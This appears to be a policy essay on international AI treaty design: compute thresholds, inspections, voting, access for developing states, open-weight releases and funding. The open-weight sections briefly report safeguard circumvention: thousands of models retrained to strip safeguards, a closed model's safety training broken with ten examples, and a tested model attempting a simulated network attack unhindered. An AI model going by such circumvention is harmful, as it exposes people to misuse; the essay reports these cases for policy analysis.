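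The plan's main weakness is that it still needs the signatures of the United States and China, which would be the hardest to get. The United States uses its control of chips against China, though inconsistently. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). Without China, the coalition would lack the country most able to build its own chip industry.

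The coalition's advantage may also shrink with time, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. The MIRI team thinks a country with few chips would need many years to cancel out that advantage this way, but warns that every delay in starting makes the agreement harder to enforce.

Another problem is that threats against non-members can fail or backfire. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and the attacks on Iran drove inspectors out of the country, though the MIRI team cites both cases as precedents. Coe, Gheorghe and Bas, in a study listed among ROCCA Lab's *Publications*, find that governments are more willing to punish a violator when many other potential violators are watching. Few states could build a frontier model soon, so the leading states might decide that punishing one of those few is not worth it.

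Poorer members would have reason to worry even if the coalition worked perfectly. Their computing power would be in data centres that other governments control, and they could not build their own if the supply stopped. Their chance of receiving it would depend on who could order a cut-off and whether they had a vote on it.

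## Who would be bound, inspected and given a vote, and for how long

The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whom the rules bind, whom inspectors visit, who gets a vote, and how long any special status lasts. A country that relied on a coalition's data centres, for example, would want a vote on any decision to cut it off. Governments would bargain over all four questions at once, since a state might accept inspectors if it had a say in where they go.

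### A list of states or a threshold

The drafters could name the states that may build frontier models, much as the NPT did with its 1967 cut-off date. A government that mainly wants stability has good reasons to like a list, because it limits the number of builders and makes clear from the first day who they are. A government that wants access will dislike the list for the same reasons, especially if it hopes to build a frontier model after the list closes.

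A capability threshold would apply to any developer, in any country, that crosses it. Most proposals set it in training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, used 10²⁶. Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much compute.

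*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published in July by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes a threshold meant to suit both kinds of government. A binding treaty would cover only the loss of control over frontier systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. States would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods, incident reports and documentation. They would keep full freedom over everything else, including content rules and industrial policy.

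The binding rules would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. States worried about stability would get enforceable rules on the worst dangers. In the same bargain, other states would get access commitments, and almost none of their developers would have new duties.

Stauffacher takes the idea from banking. After the 2008 crisis, governments agreed on extra rules that apply only to banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system. Regulators choose these banks using size, other measures and some judgement, and publish a new list every year. An AI agency could do the same with developers, so governments would have a definite list that could still change. But Stauffacher wants a binding treaty before any comparable AI disaster, whereas the international banking standards are not legally binding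 and governments agreed on them just after a crash had shown them the danger.

He also argues that a threshold is neutral because it applies "identically to American, Chinese, European and open models". That is true if crossing it triggers testing and inspection, but if the threshold marks a ban, whoever crossed it before the treaty keeps the advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI team's plan as a draft treaty that would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025, and their owners could keep using them. The treaty's starting date would divide states much as the NPT's 1967 cutoff did.

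### How a fixed threshold changes its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. The table applies annual falls of threefold and tenfold to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the bottom of Stauffacher's range, when a treaty begins.

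| Years after the treaty begins | FLOP needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | FLOP needed if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

Suppose the agency kept its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP while training became ten times more efficient each year. After three years, a developer could stay just below the threshold and train a model that would have taken almost 10²⁹ FLOP at the start. To keep covering the same level of capability, the agency would have to lower the threshold to 10²³ FLOP.

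Lowering the training-compute threshold would bind more countries. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 published models that it estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had a numerical estimate above 10²⁶, and both companies are American. A threshold of 10²⁶ would probably have covered only American developers at that time, while 10²⁵ would also have covered ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

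A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would extend the treaty much further. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. They would therefore need about ten weeks to reach 10²³. Universities and small companies in many developing countries could afford that. Some of those countries' governments would have signed the treaty believing it applied only to a few American and Chinese laboratories.

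Nobody knows how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts the gain at two- to sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a much higher figure by tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain comes from methods that help mainly at large scale. If so, developers with few chips may benefit less than the averages imply. But even a twofold gain each year would cut the compute needed to an eighth in three years.

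Growing compute budgets create the opposite problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An agency that wants to watch only the frontier would have to raise its threshold, and states trying to catch up would vote for that. States worried about proliferation would vote to lower it, which the agency would have to do if it wanted to contain a particular capability.

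Stauffacher's second condition, that a model be well beyond the state of the art, favours states that are catching up. A model that only reaches today's frontier in 2028 would not meet it, so the binding rules would not apply even if the model were as dangerous as today's best. He wants regular reviews of the threshold, but reviewing the compute figure alone would not bring such models under the rules.

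Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training. That would make the threshold last longer, but it would also bind computer scientists in every member state, including states with hardly any chips.

### Whether the leading states would accept inspectors

If the threshold for inspection were set near the frontier of AI development, inspectors would go first to the United States and China. The NPT, by contrast, requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. Kenya or Bangladesh would have little for inspectors to examine, but a strong interest in what happens in American and Chinese laboratories. A leading state would want inspectors in the data centres of its rival and any newcomer, but as few as possible in its own.

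*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes introducing inspection gradually to make it tolerable. Belfield's International AI Agency would promote access to AI as well as police it. It would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised. Later it could send coded messages to randomly chosen chips. A late reply might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, but the agency wouldn't know what the chip was being used for. On-site visits would come last, and inspectors might only check a few racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

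These limits address the concern that inspections would expose trade secrets. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because of that concern, and the treaty still has no inspectors. A monitoring system that reveals less is easier to accept, but it gives other governments less assurance. A rival government that sees only that a cluster is busy cannot tell whether the cluster is serving customers or training a forbidden model.

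Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes China, because of espionage, general hostility and Chinese anger over chip controls. Such an agency would put inspectors in American data centres without giving Washington any information about Chinese ones. It would be somewhat useful to a developing state worried about American models, but would give the US government little reason to agree to it.

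The MIRI team's draft includes both the United States and China. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP in any member state would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A French or Indian laboratory would therefore need permission from two foreign governments, while French and Indian inspectors would have no such power over American laboratories.

The draft also lets members request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but only if the Executive Council approves it unanimously. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and the accused state has no vote. That rule would make even a treaty designed mainly for stability safer.

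Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today, but could do so if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. His precedent is START, the 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years.

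Both governments had something to gain, since each could learn what it most wanted to know about the other by inspecting its missile bases. Similarly, if Washington and Beijing ever agree to limit AI training, each will want to inspect the other's largest data centres and will have to open its own in return.

That makes mutual inspection more plausible than inspection by an international agency, at least at first. As of autumn 2026, the two governments had agreed on incident alerts and planned to compare testing practices, which falls far short of either kind of inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and intelligence to verify their first arms limits in the early 1970s, and did not agree to extensive on-site inspection until 1987. AI developers would make a lot of progress during a similar fifteen-year delay. Satellites can spot a large data centre and its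 power supply, but they can't show what its chips are computing.

Developing states would also care about who sees the results. Under the MIRI draft, the technical staff would pass everything they learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China, while other members could receive summaries of model tests. A state that wanted independent knowledge of the danger would ask for the main findings to go to every member, as the IAEA's Board receives reports on safeguards. The leading states would want the details withheld, with some reason, because an account of how a model behaved dangerously could help someone reproduce the behavior.

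### Who votes

Governments that want stability will ask for a small body that can act quickly and in which they hold a veto, while those that want access will ask for one vote per country, which would give developing states a majority. Neither side has reason to give way completely. The United States would not let 134 developing countries set the rules for its companies, and those countries are wary enough of gatekeeping to reject a council with only two members.

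Scher and colleagues nevertheless propose a council of two, the United States and China. It could admit more members later, but those two would each have a veto. The council could amend the treaty by unanimous decision, while treaty members outside it could only recommend changes. Council members would pay the agency's regular budget. Scher and colleagues defend the small council mainly on grounds of speed, because fewer governments would have to agree to each rule change. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change a compute threshold immediately for 30 days.

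Speed matters here, but it does not require such a narrow council. A technical body could make emergency changes and then submit them to a broader body within the same 30 days.

Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel review the threshold on a fixed schedule. Developing states would trust the panel's independent experts more than a council of two. But the panel can only assess evidence, so governments would still need a rule for adopting any new threshold it recommended, and Stauffacher doesn't propose one.

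Another solution would be to divide the work among several bodies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects several AI institutions with different memberships, some universal and others limited to states with the relevant capabilities. Each body could then work with the members it needs, but the vote on benefits would be separate from the vote on limits. Developing states could end up with a majority in an organisation that distributes training courses and no seat in the one that decides what they may build. They would have more leverage if the same members had to approve both the limits and the aid budget.

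### How the Montreal Protocol divided votes

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how two classes of states can share power. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could take each step ten years later than rich countries. With small exceptions, rich countries stopped producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

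China and India at first refused to join, saying they could not afford the substitutes. They had leverage because hundreds of millions of new refrigerators would have undone the cuts made elsewhere. In 1990 the members set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching. The members gave the fund $160 million for three years and promised $80 million more if China and India joined, which both did.

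The committee that runs the fund has seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. The full membership uses the same double majority when it votes to speed up cuts in chemicals already under control, and those changes bind every member without new ratification. An earlier version of the rule required the support of countries accounting for at least half of total consumption of those chemicals, which gave rich countries a much stronger position.

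Unlike the NPT, the protocol also states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on receiving money and technology. A developing country that doesn't receive them can notify the other parties, who must then decide what to do and can't bring non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime.

Governments had an easier problem with the Montreal Protocol than they have with AI. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. No country's military power depended on CFCs. Scientists could also check whether the ban was working by measuring the air, a method that can't detect a secret AI training run. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC, other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions fell soon afterwards.

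The grace period was also much safer for CFCs than it would be for AI. CFCs do damage in proportion to the total amount released, so countries that used little could wait ten years without doing much harm. A single dangerous AI model could do great harm wherever its developer was based. An AI treaty could sensibly give developing countries extra time to set up a regulator, file reports or pay dues, but not to start safety-testing models above the threshold.

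The fund has also cost relatively little, receiving several billion dollars over more than three decades, roughly the price of one or two leading AI clusters in 2025.

The voting rule would be easier to copy than the grace period. Suppose an AI agency put states that host frontier developers in one group and all other members in another, and required a majority in each group for a decision. If only the United States and China were in the frontier group, a majority there would require both, so each would keep its veto. The other members would gain a joint veto. If France and India later joined the frontier group, three of the four would make a majority, and neither the United States nor China could block a decision alone.

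This arrangement would protect the leaders at the start, when their consent matters most. It would also be less stable, because a second group of states could block an urgent tightening of the rules and the leading states would have another reason to keep newcomers out of the frontier group. China might also object to its placement, since it counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol and would probably prefer to keep voting with the Group of 77.

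### How long the classes last

A leading state will usually want a treaty without an end date, so that its rivals can't plan for the day the limits lapse. A state in the lower class will want a way out. The MIRI draft favors the leaders. It would last indefinitely, and its three-yearly review conference could change nothing without the Executive Council.

Graduation would let a state move up when it met stated conditions. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, for example, a country that could not import advanced chips because its AI rules fell short could qualify later. The American tiers of 2025, by contrast, depended on one government's choice of partners. Under graduation, states seeking access would know what they had to do, and those concerned with stability would know that every large buyer had a working regulator.

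The incentive should last because chips go out of date quickly, so a buyer that stopped complying would soon need new ones. Belfield admits that such an agreement could still look like the NPT's unfair divide, and that big buyers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent it. Poorer states could also fail the test simply because they can't pay for a regulator.

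Each country that graduated would be one more able to train frontier models, so a treaty that treated its members fairly might end up with more countries racing to build them. A leading state could respond by making the conditions for graduating harder whenever a country came close to meeting them. To prevent that, the treaty would have to state the conditions in advance and let the agency's staff judge whether a country had met them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its conditions for India under American pressure, which suggests that exporters might also waive conditions under political pressure if they kept the decision.

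States will try to graduate only if they gain by it. Under the Montreal Protocol, leaving the developing class meant giving up extra time and access to the fund. Cyprus and Malta gave up developing-country status after joining the European Union, but China and South Korea still have it. Belfield's version, by contrast, would encourage states to graduate because graduates would get chips.

An expiry date would put more pressure on the leaders. If the treaty ended after ten years unless both groups voted to renew it, the United States and China would have to show progress on their promises by then. But governments would also prepare for the treaty to lapse, as Dean Rusk feared they would under a short-term NPT. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips before it begins, and they could do the same before it ended. If the renewal vote then failed, every state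 would be freed from its obligations at once, with the chips already in place.

The treaty could avoid this by letting privileges expire. For example, a special seat or veto could lapse after ten years unless both groups renewed it, while training limits and inspections stayed in force. Developing states would then have some of the leverage that non-nuclear states lost in 1995, without having to threaten the whole treaty. But a leading state might withdraw when its privilege expired, and a treaty without the United States or China would cover little of frontier AI development.

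Scheduled reviews are the least burdensome option, but they would have to be frequent. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal to reconsider the compute threshold at least once a year and another to do so every couple of months. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a threshold left unchanged for five years, the interval between NPT review conferences, would be a hundred thousand times too high to cover systems with the capability it was originally set to capture.

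*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts adjust the compute threshold when a model reaches a set score on broad capability tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Changes would be quicker and harder to manipulate than if each were put to a vote. They would also bind new developers without their governments' consent, so developing states would probably want advance notice and help with the costs each time the threshold fell. But longer notice would give those developers more time to train models that the experts had already judged to need inspection.

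## What access could consist of and on what conditions

A treaty that lowered its compute threshold over time would place new duties on developers in poorer countries, whose governments would want something in return. Most proposals offer these governments some form of access to AI. In early 2025 GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, sorted the options by what the leading states and their companies would share: the resources for developing AI (chips, data, engineers and know-how), the use of finished systems, or the money those systems earn.

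GovAI found three motives for sharing. Some people want poor countries to grow faster. Others want those countries to develop and regulate technology on their own terms, which GovAI calls technological self-determination. Leading states may want customers, diplomatic support, or other countries' compliance with safety rules. The last two motives conflict because a government seeking self-determination fears depending on a foreign supplier, while the supplier's government may see that dependence as useful influence. So it matters a great deal whether a supplier can take back what it has shared.

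### From hosted models to home-grown ones

The simplest form of access is a hosted model, which runs in the supplier's data centre and answers requests over the internet. The recipient can use the best models on sale without owning any chips, though price may be an obstacle. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries, by GovAI's figures. Companies could charge less in poor countries, but customers in rich ones might disguise their location to get the lower price.

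Hosting spreads less dangerous capability than any other form of access, because the supplier can monitor requests, refuse some and ban abusive users. But the supplier can also cut off whole countries. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, recounts how this affected European organisations in June 2026. On 2 June, Anthropic gave NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and others access to Claude Mythos 5, which could help them find flaws in their own software. Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a second model, Fable 5.

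Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The government lifted the order less than three weeks later. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 went back only to selected US-based organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Washington had not accused the Europeans of breaking any rule, and many of their governments were its military allies. A developing state without a written guarantee could hardly expect better treatment.

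An open-weight model gives the recipient more control. A health ministry can run it on its own computers, keep patients' records in the country and retrain it on local languages. The developer can't later change or retire the ministry's copy, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. But the recipient also gets whatever dangerous abilities the model has, and can remove its safeguards.

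The ministry still needs computers to run the model. Webster (2026) says in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open-weight models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity. Most poor countries would have to use a smaller version or rent computing power.

Donors could subsidise cloud computing for a country, or several countries could share a pool of computing power, as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN. Either would let a country run larger models and adapt them more thoroughly. The data centre's owner could still cut off access, leaving the country with a model it could not run, so a pool's location matters. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found only 30 countries with public cloud regions offering GPUs, the processors used for AI. The United States and China had nearly half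 of these regions.

Users could also train models on a pool that its donors never intended. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $50 million and could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in roughly ten weeks. GovAI suggests that cloud companies could look for such training runs by classifying what customers' chips are doing. A monitored pool would therefore be much safer than the same chips scattered among private owners.

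Chips that the recipient owns are harder to take back. The supplier can refuse to sell replacements, which will hurt the owner within a few years, but until then the owner can run or train almost anything on them unseen, or resell them. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. The US Justice Department has since broken it up. Designers could build controls into future chips, though GovAI thinks these need substantial research first.

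Help with training models gives a country the most independence, because it learns to build the next model as well as use the current one. The supplier can't take back what its engineers have taught, and a military laboratory could use the same knowledge. Leading states will be least willing to offer this help, and it may achieve less than recipients hope. Methods are of little use without chips, and trained people can leave, so a programme meant to build up one country's AI industry could end up supplying engineers to another's. GovAI cites a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

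### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without being able to make a bomb, because producing the material for a bomb requires a separate plant. AI has no equivalent of that plant, and the same general model that helps a biologist understand how a virus infects cells might help someone else make the virus more dangerous. Mythos can find a software flaw for a defender to repair or for an attacker to use.

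Suppliers can partly separate helpful uses from harmful ones by sharing narrow systems. A program that only reads chest X-rays, for example, can't write malicious software. GovAI recommends starting with applications for health, farming and public services, along with basic digital infrastructure, because their risks are low. This would do a lot of good in countries where many people lack a reliable internet connection, but it would not satisfy a government that wants its own AI industry.

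The other method is to host a general model and block dangerous requests. A hospital and a bank could then use the same model under different rules. However, these restrictions exist only in the hosting service, so anyone who gets the model's weights can remove them.

Hosted access is therefore the closest match to imported reactor fuel, but it gives the buyer much less time to respond if the supplier cuts it off. A power reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, so its owner has time to look for another supplier. Anthropic's customers lost access to the two models on the day the order arrived.

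Published weights have the opposite problem, because an agency that regretted sharing them could not recall the copies. A reactor uses up its fuel, whereas people can copy a model without limit. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't close a published one.

### The dispute over open-weight models

People who want to restrict open-weight releases start from the fact that a release cannot be undone. The developer of a closed model can repair or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

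In recent tests, AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to repair their systems using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of a Chinese model shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. Testers asked it to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active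 defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank. A rural hospital with old software and no security staff would be closer to the test conditions.

The gap may be smaller in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI still released the model, and could argue that doing so added little risk because other companies' open-weight models had done about as well.

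Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models could undermine safety. If governments restrict them without providing a supervised alternative, he says, users will turn to smuggled chips, informal copies and foreign providers that nobody audits. Countries without large data centres would lose one of their few ways to have AI of their own. He adds that closing the weights does not stop people from removing safeguards. In a 2024 experiment, researchers broke the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents.

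Much of the American technology industry also opposes restrictions. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter arguing that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 companies that signed it. Anthropic had not signed when Axios published *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Commercial interest explains some of these positions, since Nvidia, which signed, sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells closed models. But Google and OpenAI also signed, although most of their models are closed.

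Sceptics add that people raised similar fears in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, and in 2023, when it released GPT-4 (Interconnects, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*). Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that focusing on keeping AI from bad actors gives a few companies more power and distracts governments from strengthening their computer systems.

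Gomes is persuasive about models that are already public, because a ban would mostly stop law-abiding users. He is less persuasive about future models. Although smugglers can move chips once they are made, nobody can download weights that a developer hasn't published, though a spy might steal them. A company can also close a retraining service once researchers expose its weakness. Earlier false alarms are weak evidence about future models too, since GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, while Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws. Gomes also wants controls built into chips and an international institution similar to the IAEA, so his argument supports openness under a system that doesn't exist yet.

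The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more useful test called "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to what people can already do. By this test, the first open-weight model to reach a new level of hacking skill adds serious risk, while the fifth adds little. An agency could ask developers to delay the first such release until defenders had fixed the flaws it could exploit. Developing states would lose some months of access, but they might gain the most from the delay because their hospitals and ministries often take the longest to update old software. They would have good reason to object if the delay had no end date.

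No such rule would work without China, whose companies publish the best open-weight models. Webster thinks Beijing has the power to stop these releases but has not decided how to balance openness against security. In a July 2026 speech, Xi both encouraged open source and called for better protection against loss of control. Publishing weights wins Chinese companies users and attention abroad, and it suits those that have too few chips to serve every customer themselves.

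The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by October 2026, and relied on measures such as bans on government purchases (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Even a complete American ban would not stop a Kenyan company from downloading the models.

One of developing states' most independent forms of access therefore depends on a decision that Beijing could reverse. These states also get models that follow Chinese rules on speech. Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, notes that DeepSeek's model refuses questions about the Tiananmen Square crackdown or gives the official account. Retraining can change some of these responses, but a ministry has to notice the problem first. If the United States and China ever agree to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, they will probably restrict open-weight releases early on.

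### Conditions on access

An agency can attach lasting conditions only to access it can withdraw. It could require a state to pass an inspection every year to keep using a hosted model or a compute pool. It cannot take back published weights or completed training, so it can check the recipient only before providing them.

Leading states would want to reserve access for countries that comply with safety rules. GovAI thinks this could give states a reason to join an agreement they would otherwise ignore. Muğurtay also warns that AI exports and aid without conditions can help governments surveil their citizens. He cites data showing that 64 countries imported 155 Chinese AI projects between 2000 and 2017, and notes that France and other rich democracies export surveillance technology too.

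Developing states would object that the supplier can keep adding conditions, as nuclear exporters did. GovAI describes a more cynical possibility, where a leading state restricts trade in something that would have spread through the market anyway, then offers to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The abandoned American diffusion rule came close to this, since it would have let a middle-tier government double its chip limit by signing an agreement with Washington.

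Part of this objection would disappear if the treaty listed the conditions suppliers may set. It could let them require secure data centres, inspections and a ban on certain weapons work. It could also forbid terms that mainly protect the supplier's market, such as a promise not to develop competing models or to use only one company's cloud. GovAI mentions both as terms that would undermine a recipient's independence. Leading states would lose some influence, and their companies would complain about paying to train competitors. But a government that insists on terms that protect its companies' market will find it hard to argue that its conditions are about safety.

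Suspension after a breach is harder to design. A leading state will insist on being able to stop a dangerous use within minutes, without waiting for a committee. A recipient will object that the supplier could invent a breach, and that switching off a model used in clinics punishes patients. The treaty could let the supplier suspend access without the agency's approval for two weeks, after which the agency would have to confirm the breach or restore the service. It could also exempt health systems unless they were the source of the danger. American officials would probably resist giving an international body the final word on a national security order like the one in June 2026.

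A country has less to fear from suspension if it has an alternative. An agency could require suppliers to let users take their data and adapted models elsewhere, and could pay for connections to at least two suppliers. It could also create an AI version of the IAEA's fuel bank by keeping a capable model on its own computers for members whose supplier had cut them off without cause. Developers would object that someone could steal the agency's copy. The agency could reduce that risk by holding an older model, which would keep a tax office or a clinic running but would disappoint a government that wanted the most advanced models.

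### Who would pay

Developing states would want the agency funded by assessed contributions, which members are required to pay, because they have seen at the IAEA how unreliable voluntary funding can be. GovAI notes that only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. If members shared the $3 billion target of the proposed UN fund for AI on the same scale, the United States would owe about $660 million and China about $600 million. Both could afford this, but even with compulsory dues, some members might pay late, as some do at the IAEA. American politicians would also ask why taxpayers should finance foreign competitors.

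Leading states would prefer to give voluntarily, especially computing time from their own companies. Donating computing time costs the supplier less than donating cash and brings it customers. Recipients would object that free credits for one company's cloud could make them dependent on that company, and that the donor decides who gets them. Money would let each government pay for what it needed, including electricity or teachers, though donors would worry about corruption.

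AI companies could also contribute. GovAI describes a proposal called the Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Such a promise is easier to make before the profits exist, but it doesn't help a country that needs funds now. OpenAI once capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was planning to drop that structure to attract investment.

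A mixed system would probably be the easiest to agree on. Members could pay assessed dues for a minimum package of training, language data and shared computing, and donors could add voluntary projects. As the Montreal Protocol does, the treaty could relax recipients' duties if the dues didn't arrive, but it would still require safety tests on dangerous models. Without a link like this, a leading state could stop paying and still benefit from everyone else's restraint.

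### Building a model together

States that distrust every supplier could build a frontier model together. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose a partnership of mid-sized economies, mainly in Europe, that would pool chips, electricity, researchers and data. Members could use its models without another government's permission. They would also help decide how to train and test the models, a role that even a generous supplier is unlikely to offer.

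Until recently, a partnership would have needed to put nearly all its chips in one place, with more power than any single European site can provide. New methods of distributed training let partners train one model across data centres in different countries. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising of these methods at the scale of the largest frontier models. They also point out that pooling chips does not increase their number, and that Europe has only about a tenth of the AI compute operating in the United States. Since the partners would still buy most of their chips from American companies, the US government could slow them down.

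A partnership would add another frontier developer, as would Macron's plan for a shared open-source model, and leading states would see that as proliferation. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a group of democratic governments would face less short-term competitive pressure than private laboratories do, but accept that this would not automatically make the group safer. Its members might feel pressure to catch up after spending billions. The members could reassure others by opening their data centres to the agency's inspectors from the start, which might also embarrass the United States and China into opening theirs.

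Few developing states could join as full partners. Abecassis and colleagues expect a leading cluster to cost $20 billion or more in 2028. If ten countries split that equally, each would pay at least $2 billion, close to a tenth of what Kenya's government collects in a year. India could afford it, and has engineers, a large market and language data to contribute, but might prefer to lead its own project. Brazil has plenty of renewable electricity, and Malaysia has data centres. The Gulf states have money and energy, though they are already rich. These countries would have something to bargain with, while most others would join as customers or junior members. If votes were proportional to money, the partnership would itself divide its members into two classes.

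Smaller projects are more realistic for the rest. Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which all have Swahili speakers, could together collect Swahili recordings and texts, rent computing power and adapt an existing model for their clinics and schools. They would not need a frontier cluster, and leading states would have little reason to object. At present, though, the best model to start from would probably be Chinese.
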